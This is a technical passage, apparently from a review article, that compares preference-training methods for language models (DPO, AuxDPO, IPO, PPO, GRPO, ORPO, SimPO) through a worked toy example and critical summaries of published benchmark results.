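Their smallest example has a good answer with a reward of 2, a middling answer with a reward of 1 and a bad answer with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, so coverage is as good as it can be. The policy has only one parameter, $\theta$:

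$$\pi_\theta(\text{middling})=\frac{e^{\theta}}{Z},\qquad \pi_\theta(\text{good})=\frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z},\qquad \pi_\theta(\text{bad})=\frac{1}{Z}$$

A positive $\theta$ favors the middling answer over the good one, and a negative $\theta$ does the reverse. No value raises both above the bad answer.

With $\beta=1$, which matches the published results, the predicted reward gap between the middling and bad answers is $\theta$. The true gap is 1, so comparisons between these two answers raise $\theta$, while comparisons that include the good answer lower it. With 50 comparisons of the middling and bad answers and 5 of each other pair, the DPO loss is lowest at $\theta=0.40$. The labels contain no errors, since each verdict occurs exactly as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and multiplying all the counts by a million would give the same result.

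| Method | Good answer, unbalanced counts | Average reward, unbalanced counts | Good answer, 10 comparisons per pair | Average reward, 10 comparisons per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 1.00 | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 21% | 0.90 | 48% | 1.17 |
| IPO | 30% | 0.97 | 37% | 1.03 |
| AuxDPO | 51% | 1.20 | 51% | 1.20 |

With unbalanced counts, DPO leaves the good answer less likely than the bad one (32%) and the middling one (47%), and the average reward falls. IPO shifts the policy in the same wrong direction, but by less. With equal counts and the same rewards and network, DPO correctly favors the good answer. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise the average reward in either case, because it optimizes $\theta$ for the policy's expected reward rather than for fit to the comparisons.

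### A correction with extra variables

AuxDPO, the correction that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds a trainable number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each answer in the data. The loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(m+\delta_w-\delta_l\big)$$

These numbers can account for preferences that the network can't express. Without a restriction, they could fit every label and leave the policy with nothing to learn. A penalty therefore pushes them towards combinations whose effects on the policy's parameters cancel out.

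In the example, the good and middling answers must therefore have the same $\delta$, since any change in $\theta$ raises one and lowers the other. The true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 are then the sum of two parts: 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which the policy can approximately express, and 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which $\delta$ represents. The policy no longer has to fit the middling answer's advantage over the bad one, so $\theta$ settles at −0.50 for both sets of counts.

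This solution comes from an approximation that is accurate only when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference model. With $\beta$ at 1, the exact RLHF objective is highest at a $\theta$ of about −1.0, where the good answer has a probability of 67% and the average reward is 1.42. AuxDPO moves $\theta$ in the right direction but only half as far. The approximation could be worse at a $\beta$ of 0.1, which is common in practice.

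Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. They measured how often each model gave a chosen answer a higher score than a rejected one, both on new examples from the training dataset and on a different dataset. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons, and IPO beat AuxDPO in only one. They also had the Llama 3.1 8B models answer the MMLU-Pro questions.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
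|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

A 14-point gain on a knowledge exam is surprisingly large for training on general chat preferences. Some of the gain may come from answering in the expected format, which would not require new knowledge. AuxDPO used much more memory than DPO in the 8-billion-parameter runs, about 82 GiB on most of the GPUs compared with 29 GiB.

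### Does this matter for large networks?

A one-parameter policy is an extreme case. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, while the UltraFeedback data that Gopalan and colleagues describe has about 340,000 pairs, or at most 680,000 answers. If the gradients of those answers' log-probabilities are linearly independent, small parameter changes can produce any combination of implicit rewards for them. The network could then fit the true reward gap for every pair, and how often each pair occurs would no longer affect the best solution on those pairs.

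Real training may not get that far, because similar answers have nearly parallel gradients, so giving them very different rewards requires large parameter changes, and most DPO runs stop after a few epochs at a low learning rate. Frequent types of comparison can therefore still have more influence than rare ones. Fitting the training answers also does not determine how the network behaves on all other answers.

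The same count of parameters raises a question about why AuxDPO helps. If the gradients are independent, only $\delta = 0$ satisfies its condition exactly, and the method reduces to DPO. For large networks, Gopalan and colleagues apply the condition approximately to one batch at a time and add a term that keeps $\delta$ away from zero. Some of AuxDPO's benefit at this scale may therefore come from another effect, such as making the policy fit one-sided labels less closely.

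Their tests with fewer trainable parameters fit the theory better. AuxDPO's advantage was especially clear when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which is a set of weights added to the frozen original model. AuxDPO often still did better when they trained the whole network. This could mean that large networks also fall short of the optimum or that AuxDPO helps for other reasons, but the tests don't show which.

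In the delta learning experiments, training Tülu 3 8B on pairs of weak answers raised its average score. Those pairs resemble the unbalanced data in the three-answer example, because the best answers never appear. The reversal in the example is therefore not the usual result at that size, although it could occur on particular types of prompt without showing up in an average over 11 benchmarks. Developers who train only small adapters have more reason to check for it, and to include comparisons between good and middling answers as well as between middling and bad ones.

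## Does DPO match reinforcement learning on fresh samples?

Reinforcement learning should avoid some of these failures by training on fresh samples. Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that DPO matched or outperformed PPO, but later comparisons with better-tuned PPO mostly found that PPO did better. The gap varies by task and often shrinks when DPO also trains on fresh samples.

### The 2023 comparison

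Rafailov and colleagues began with a task where they knew the true reward. They gave GPT-2 Large the opening of a film review and trained it to continue in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the preference labels and scored the results. Their 22 training runs included four KL targets for PPO and four values of $\beta$ for DPO, and they measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO earned the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with PPO runs that trained directly on the classifier's score.

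That last result shows that PPO had not reached its own optimum, not that preference pairs are a better training signal than the true reward. The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective earns, by definition, the highest reward possible at its KL divergence, so DPO could not have beaten a fully optimized PPO policy trained on the true reward. The experiment is good evidence that DPO was easier to optimize, but weak evidence about what well-tuned PPO could do.

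The next test was summarizing Reddit posts with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. PPO's results got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO's were more stable. When human raters compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

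Both models then summarized news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. PPO had trained on extra Reddit posts without preference labels, so one might have expected it to generalize better.

None of these models had more than 6 billion parameters, and the dialogue test had no working PPO baseline. As a substitute, Rafailov and colleagues sampled 128 answers from the SFT model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this method. But picking the best of 128 samples moves the policy at most about 3.9 nats of KL divergence from the SFT model. PPO can move it further, which can make the answers better or worse.

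### Better-tuned PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for the settings PPO needs. One of their tests was APPS, a set of programming problems whose solutions a program can check. The table gives the share of problems that Code Llama 34B solved in at least one of five attempts. Iterative DPO alternates between sampling new pairs and training on them.

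| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO with a batch size of 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With normalized advantages | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

An advantage is how much better a sample does than the value function predicted, and normalizing puts the advantages in a batch on a common scale. The moving reference model slowly follows the policy, which lets the policy move further from its starting point.

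PPO clearly beat iterative DPO with all three changes, but with none of them it lost badly to both DPO and the model it started from. A researcher who used PPO without the changes would have concluded that DPO was better, which helps explain why published comparisons disagree.

Dialogue was less sensitive to these settings. On Anthropic's dialogues, Llama 2 7B scored an average of 0.611 after DPO, 0.706 after the basic version of PPO and 0.718 after the tuned version, as measured by a separate reward model. GPT-4 preferred the tuned PPO model's answers in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, with 28% ties.

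The most one-sided result is on CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems and SFT 15.2%, while DPO solved none and wrote mostly meaningless code. The DPO run seems to have collapsed, so this result is a poor guide to the normal gap between the methods. The abstract's claim that PPO wins "in all cases" also has exceptions. On the introductory APPS problems, for example, Code Llama 7B scored 30.0% after SFT and 29.4% after PPO.

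A second comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found a much smaller gap. The researchers trained Tülu 2 13B with each method on five preference datasets, using the same labeled pairs for both (up to 60,908 per dataset). They averaged scores on 11 benchmarks by category.

| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | PPO's lead in coding | PPO's lead in truthfulness | PPO's lead in safety |
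|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where voters often preferred toxic answers and DPO learned more of that preference than PPO.

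The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across datasets.

PPO can also train on prompts that nobody has labeled, because its reward model can score the answers. This comparison leaves out that advantage. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, Ivison and colleagues used PPO to raise accuracy on the GSM8K test from 46% after SFT to 62%. The larger reward model helped less with general skills, raising PPO's overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8 with UltraFeedback prompts.

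On Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with the larger reward model 65.8. A sentence in the paper puts DPO ahead on this model, which contradicts the paper's own results. Adding more mathematics and programming prompts then lowered PPO's average to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3, even though the same researchers had used PPO successfully on another model.

### Changing only the source of the answers

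DPO and PPO differ in their loss functions and in where their answers come from. To isolate the effect of sampling, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss for both offline and online training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Offline training drew its answer pairs from a fixed dataset. Online training sampled both answers from the current policy and used a preference model trained on the same dataset to label the better one.

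The experiment covered four tasks: Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and Chatbot Arena conversations. A separate "golden" preference model judged the results. Online training had a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its best checkpoints beat the best offline ones on every task. The difference was larger for summaries and helpful dialogue. Both methods eventually over-optimized.

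Tang and colleagues' tuning favored offline training, since they combined results from many offline settings but used a single group of settings online. But they compared the methods at equal KL divergence rather than equal compute, and online training takes much more compute. They also used IPO on T5X models, so their results may not carry over exactly to DPO or to newer models.

### Online and iterative DPO

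DPO can also use new samples. Iterative DPO works in rounds:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model, a person or a program judges the answers.
3. The developer pairs a better answer with a worse one for each prompt.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, usually with the current policy as the reference model.
5. The trained policy writes the answers for the next round.

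Online DPO shortens the round to one training step, so the policy that writes the answers is always the latest one. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes semi-online DPO, a range of options in between. One copy of the model generates answers while another trains, and the generator receives the trained parameters every $s$ steps. Setting $s$ to 1 gives online DPO. With $s$ at 100 and 64 prompts per step, the generator can answer 6,400 prompts before it needs an update, so generation can run alongside training.

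Replacing the reference model each round weakens the original KL constraint. If the reward stays the same and every round reaches its optimum, the policy after $K$ rounds is

$$\pi_K(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(K\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This is the optimum of a single round with $\beta$ divided by $K$. In the three-answer example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, one round at $\beta=1$ gives the best answer a probability of 34%. Two rounds raise it to 66%, the same as a single round at $\beta=0.5$, and four rounds raise it to about 95%. Iterative DPO can therefore improve on ordinary DPO partly because it moves the model further from the original reference model, which can also lead it to exploit errors in the reward model.

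Xu and colleagues tested this approach on SafeRLHF, a dataset of risky questions with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They started with Llama 2 7B after SFT on general instructions. The helpfulness scores in the table are relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
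| SFT on safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| SFT on safe answers, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Iterative DPO matched reinforcement learning in safety but not in helpfulness. Much of its improvement over ordinary DPO required no new samples, since SFT on the dataset's safe answers, together with stricter filtering, raised the safety rate from 55.4% to 95.8%. But the filtering made the model less helpful, because it removed the pairs of two safe answers, which had trained the model to be helpful.

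On Anthropic's dialogues, iterative DPO raised the average reward from 0.611 to 0.678, compared with 0.718 for PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 36% of comparisons and iterative DPO's in 28%, and rated the rest as ties. On APPS, iterative DPO did worse than the SFT model at all three model sizes tested, even though the tests used to label its programs were almost perfectly accurate.

The way Xu and colleagues built the programming pairs may partly explain the poor result. They sampled five programs per problem, and when none was correct, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. The chosen answers on the hardest problems were therefore not fresh samples, and the model may have assigned them very low probability.

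### Comparisons with GRPO

Much recent reinforcement learning uses GRPO, which samples a group of answers to one prompt and scores each against the rest. With $r_i$ for the reward of answer $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and gets it right once, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58, so it raises the probability of the correct answer and lowers that of the others. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Online DPO also compares answers to the same prompt, but only two at a time.

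*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared GRPO with offline methods on Qwen 2.5 models trained on GSM8K problems. The DPO pairs came from the model's own answers. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best GRPO variant solved 58.0% of the test problems and DPO solved 49.1%. But SFT on the dataset's solutions, which also uses no fresh samples, reached 54.4%, so the lack of fresh samples can't be the only reason for DPO's lower score. All the methods used the same learning rate, $10^{-6}$, which may have suited some better than others.

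At 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 32.5% and DPO scored 34.0%. At 1.5 billion, five methods including DPO and GRPO scored within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a benchmark of harder competition problems. Two other GRPO variants did worse than DPO on GSM8K, and one of them fell to 5.2%. Li did not run GRPO at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether GRPO's lead would last in larger models.

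In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO, KTO and GRPO, each once on offline answers from other models and once on fresh answers from the policy. The same reward model scored both kinds of answers, and every run used the same number of examples. Training on fresh answers gave win rates on AlpacaEval 2 that were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on offline answers. Even GRPO did much worse on offline data, so on this task the loss function alone can't explain the gap between DPO and reinforcement learning.

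### Why fresh samples might help

One explanation, found in the theoretical results of Song and colleagues, is that fresh samples improve coverage by including answers missing from the original pairs. Xu and colleagues illustrated this with an artificial problem of eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the data. The reward model made similar mistakes about missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty limited their effect on the policy.

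Tang and colleagues tested whether wider coverage or better answers in the offline data could explain the gap, and concluded that neither convincingly did. Using offline data that resembled the starting policy's own answers reliably helped. This suggests that the variety of answers in the data matters less than how likely the policy is to write them.

Another explanation is that a separate reward model generalizes better than DPO's implicit reward, so it gives useful scores to new answers. If this were the main cause, better judges should produce better policies. Tang and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a model judged answers and how well it wrote them. Their offline policies were better than the online ones at picking the winner in a pair, yet wrote worse answers. Ivison and colleagues found that reward models that were much better at choosing among 16 samples brought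 only small overall gains when used for PPO. A reward model can still help because it can easily label fresh answers.

The third explanation starts from the idea that judging an answer can be easier than writing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), as Liu and colleagues summarize it, attributes the advantage of online methods to a simpler search over policies. A rule such as "the program passes its tests" is short, while a policy that writes passing programs is complicated. Online methods learn the rule first, so they only have to consider policies that do well under some simple reward. DPO has to find the complicated policy directly from the preference pairs.

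This would explain why PPO has its clearest advantage in programming. But iterative DPO had the same tests to judge its programs on APPS and still did worse than SFT, so an easy way to judge answers is not enough on its own. PPO also learned from every sample it drew, while iterative DPO formed pairs from only five samples and sometimes replaced the chosen one. No experiment described here tests these possible explanations separately.

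### Matching online training with offline data

Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how people misjudge probabilities, which is the part of prospect theory that KTO leaves out. They argue that training should use answers in proportion to the probabilities people perceive. Fresh samples match these perceived probabilities more closely than offline data do, and the limits PPO and GRPO place on changes in token probabilities bring training closer still.

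If this is right, offline data should also work if training adjusts for the difference. The humanline version of a loss makes two changes. The first is that every $k$ steps, the program calculates the loss, copies the policy into the reference model, and only then updates the policy. The reference model is then one update behind, so the log-ratios measure recent changes rather than those since the start of training.

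The second change limits each token's probability ratio between the policy and the reference model to between 0.22 and 4.48. A token outside this range stops contributing to the gradient. In ordinary DPO, a few tokens with extreme ratios can dominate the log-ratio of a whole answer.

With these changes, DPO, KTO and GRPO trained only on offline data matched their online versions on AlpacaEval 2. Most of the gain came from updating the reference model, and doing so every four steps worked as well as every step. Without the limit on token ratios, however, the offline versions still did worse than the online ones.

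The "up to six times faster" figure refers to GRPO. Online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as ordinary offline GRPO, and the humanline version took about twice as long. The offline answers already existed, so this comparison probably leaves out the time spent writing and scoring them. A developer who has to create the data first would save less time, unless several runs can share the data.

With humanline training, GRPO also needed new answers less often for mathematics. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with fresh samples drawn every 64 steps instead of every step, keeping the total amount of data the same. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse with this less frequent sampling, but the humanline version reached 59.3% on MATH500, the same as fully online training. Humanline training collapsed when the reference model was updated at every step, but worked when it was updated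 every 12 to 24 steps.

The DPO gradient can explain the instability. When the reference model is only one step behind, most log-ratios are small, so most pairs keep a weight near 0.5. Because the weight barely shrinks, it does little to restrain DPO as it normally would. Liu and colleagues also had to adjust the learning rate or the limit on gradient size when they switched to the humanline losses.

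Not all offline data worked. Liu and colleagues divided the answers into four groups by their average log-probability per token under the starting model, and training on the lowest group gave clearly worse results than training on the others. The averages in that group ranged from −1.03 to −0.36, or typical token probabilities of about 36% to 70%. The successful offline data were therefore already fairly close to what the model would write, which is consistent with Tang and colleagues' findings.

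These results support the training method more than the theory about human perception. GPT-4.1 judged the chat answers and a program checked the mathematics, so no experiment measured how people perceive the model's probabilities. A moving reference model may help simply because it lets the policy move further from its starting point than a fixed one would. Xu and colleagues got a similar benefit from a slowly moving reference model in PPO.

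### Transfer to new kinds of text

In 2023, DPO did better than PPO when a model trained on Reddit posts summarized news. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) repeated this test with newer models and more methods in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. The table gives win rates for Llama 3.1 8B against the reference summaries, as judged by GPT-5 nano. All the training data came from Reddit.

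| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

DPO has a far higher win rate than GRPO and PPO on Reddit posts, the training domain, and all three methods have almost the same win rate on news. DPO therefore has a much larger gap between the two domains. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO specializes too much in its training domain and that GRPO prevents this. But GRPO's gap is small mainly because it improved so little on the posts it trained on. PPO lost 15 points on those posts, which suggests a poorly tuned run.

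Results for the other model, Olmo 3 7B, don't support a general advantage in transfer either. After SFT on news summaries and preference training on Reddit data, it won 60.4% of comparisons on news with DPO and 52.1% with GRPO. A developer who cares about performance on news should compare these two win rates, regardless of the models' scores on Reddit.

Training data from the new domain helped more than changing the method. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model write summaries of news articles and treated them as better than the originals. With these pairs, Llama 3.1 8B won 78.5% of comparisons on news after DPO, 80.2% after GRPO and 83.0% after KTO. SFT on the larger model's summaries did just as well, at 83.4%. A tenth of the data gave nearly the same results.

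The models trained on this data wrote much less varied summaries. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries per article and measured how much they differed in meaning. The score fell from 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data to 0.07 or 0.08 for the offline methods trained on the new pairs. PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO 0.25. Many of the offline models' summaries followed one template that began "The article discusses", whatever the subject. The judge didn't penalize this because it was given only one summary at a time.

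## Do the successors beat DPO when all are tuned alike?

PPO could look much better or much worse than DPO depending on how well researchers had tuned it. Tuning also affects comparisons between DPO and the many losses proposed to replace it. Most papers that introduce a new loss report that it beats DPO, but much of the advantage tends to disappear when someone else tunes every method.

### Why a new loss usually wins in its own paper

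People who propose a new loss have more reason to tune it than to tune its rivals. This matters for DPO because its results depend heavily on $\beta$. Liao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with several values of $\beta$. The training curves looked much alike, but only a $\beta$ of 0.01 gave a fairly good score on MT-Bench. The other values scored much lower, some below the SFT model. A researcher who tried only one of those other values would have reported a very weak DPO baseline.

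Results on one model family may not carry over to another. For example, Chen and colleagues' reward calibration improved Mistral 7B far more than Qwen2.5 7B. If the judge favors long answers, a training loss can also score higher by making the model write more.

Chance can also make a loss look better or worse than DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a win rate near 12% has a standard error of about 1 point, which is as large as some reported gains. And if 20 losses are all as good as DPO, comparing each with DPO at the usual 5% significance level will, on average, produce one false positive.

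### ORPO, a loss without a reference model

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) found that using SFT to train a small model only on the chosen answers in Anthropic's dialogues also made the rejected answers more likely. They therefore added a penalty to the SFT loss to make the rejected answers less likely.

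Write $p(y\mid x)$ for the exponential of an answer's average log-probability per token, which is a typical token probability. Its odds are $p/(1-p)$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Hong and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.25 for their larger models.

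The pair from the SimPO example has average log-probabilities of −0.6 for the chosen answer and −1.1 for the rejected one. The typical token probabilities are 0.549 and 0.333, so the odds are 1.22 and 0.50. The log of their ratio, 2.44, is 0.89, which gives a penalty of $-\log\sigma(0.89)=0.344$. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the total loss is 0.6 + 0.034 = 0.634. In this example, the downward push on the rejected answer's average log-probability is only about 4% as strong as the upward push on the chosen answer's, so ORPO is mostly SFT with a mild correction.

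ORPO needs no reference model, which halves the number of times the training program has to run a model on each pair. (DPO gets most of the same saving if the developer stores the reference log-probabilities in advance.)

The comparisons in the ORPO paper have several of the weaknesses described above. Mistral 7B trained with ORPO scored 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and Zephyr, the DPO model, scored 11.0%, but each figure has a standard error of about 1 point. On Anthropic's dialogues, ORPO beat DPO 42% of the time with 125 million parameters, 49% with 350 million and 71% with 1.3 billion. The judge was a reward model that Hong and colleagues trained on the same dataset. They also report that Llama 2 7B produced output too poor to evaluate after SFT and three epochs of DPO, and take this as support for ORPO. A failed training run is a more likely explanation, since others have trained Llama 2 models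 with DPO successfully.

### The March 2026 study

Li's study, which was also the source of the earlier comparison with GRPO on GSM8K problems, tested many losses using the same code, optimizer and learning rate. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems and tested them mainly on its 1,319 test problems. The study took about 240 training runs and 235 GPU-hours, and cost roughly $700.

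The largest experiment tested 20 losses, including DPO, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each. Li compared each of the other 19 losses with DPO using Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets of runs to vary by different amounts. To account for the 19 comparisons, Li used the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the p-value threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.05/19, or about 0.0026.

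| Loss | GSM8K accuracy | Standard deviation | p-value against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6% | 1.8 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | below 0.0001 |

No loss was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use ordinary DPO.

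This is weaker evidence of equality than it sounds. Li estimates that five runs give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but ORPO's 4.1-point lead was not statistically significant after correction. Without the correction, the 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. The experiment doesn't settle whether ORPO is better on this task.

A bug also casts doubt on the variation between runs. Li discovered afterwards that the training code had ignored the random seed when ordering the examples. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical in all five runs, yet every method's accuracy differed from run to run. The significance tests depend on this variation, but its source is unclear because the models always picked their most likely next token during testing. Li fixed the bug and retrained SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO at this size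 with three seeds each, but did not retrain ORPO.

### Rankings that change with scale and marking

The next table shows GSM8K accuracy at each model size, using the corrected runs for 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, Li trained only a small LoRA adapter. The main scores count a correct answer only if it is in the required format, while the lenient scores also accept correct numbers in other formats.

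| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO is the worst method at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. Li attributes the reversal to scale and recommends SimPO for models of at least 7 billion parameters trained with LoRA. But under lenient marking, DPO comes first at 7 billion and SimPO drops to fourth. Li acknowledges that format contributes to the reversal, and the lenient scores suggest that format explains most of it.

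Format matters even more at 3 billion parameters, where the untrained model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% under lenient marking. Li also trained this model with LoRA, got nearly the same strict scores as with full training, and concluded that LoRA had not caused the reversal. That is a weak test, because format errors largely determine the scores at this size. Li did not run full training at 7 billion parameters for comparison.

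SimPO's poor results on the smaller models may come from its settings. Li used a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a target margin $\gamma$ of 0.5. To reach that target, the chosen answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected answer's by 5, so a typical token in the chosen answer must be about 148 times as likely as one in the rejected answer. With a $\beta$ of 2 and a $\gamma$ of 1, both within the range SimPO's inventors recommend, the difference needs to be only 0.5, which makes the token about 1.6 times as likely. Li's comparison therefore has the same flaw as many papers that propose a new loss, which don't tune the methods they compare against.

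### Is the choice of loss worth only one point?

Li's summary attributes about 50 points to model scale, about 10 to the training paradigm, about 9 to training online rather than offline, and about 1 to the choice of loss. The 1-point estimate fits the results at the two smallest sizes before the bug fix, where DPO, IPO and KTO scored within 0.7 and 1.2 points of one another. In the corrected runs at 1.5 billion parameters, the gap was 3.2 points, and all three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs. At 7 billion parameters, KTO scored 3.6 points below DPO and 5.6 below SimPO.

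The 50-point gain from scale needs similar caution, because most of it was present before preference training began. DPO's score rose from 34.0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 83.9% at 7 billion, but the models' scores differed by even more before that training. The figure is useful for choosing which model to train, but not for choosing a loss for a given model.

The differences nearly vanished on other tasks. On MATH, where the scores were almost equal, SimPO rose from last place to second. Li also tested six trained versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks of science questions and common sense, and all six averaged within 0.3 points of the untrained model. This shows that a little training on school mathematics barely affects other skills. Li didn't test training on general chat data, so the results don't show how the losses would compare there.

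### A comparison with separate tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tuned eight losses separately, usually trying at least six values of $\beta$ and several learning rates for each. This took about 651 GPU-days, more than 60 times the GPU time of Li's study, which helps explain why such tuning is rare.

The best settings varied widely. DPO did best with a $\beta$ of 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B on chat data and 0.1 for Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics. SimPO's best $\beta$ was between 0.5 and 2 for chat and summaries but 20 for mathematics, 200 times the value Li used.

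The table gives win rates on Reddit summaries and on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, along with accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | ArenaHard, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.6 | 2.6 | 66.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 91.2 | 19.0 | 83.0 |
| SFT, then IPO | 91.4 | 19.1 | 82.4 |
| SFT, then SimPO | 91.6 | 21.5 | 78.9 |
| SFT, then ORPO's penalty | 90.2 | 20.9 | 83.0 |

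The four losses perform almost equally well on summaries. SimPO leads on ArenaHard, but the lead is uncertain because the scores have confidence intervals of about 2 points either way. On GSM8K, SimPO scored 4 points below DPO, the same gap as in Li's 7-billion-parameter study under lenient marking. Two studies with different data and settings therefore give little reason to prefer SimPO for mathematics at this size.

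ORPO did well only after Gorbatovski and colleagues changed it. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, the original single-stage version had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Running SFT first and then training on the penalty alone raised this to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%, but lost ORPO's main attraction, which was training in a single stage. Adding a tunable $\beta$ to the penalty helped further.

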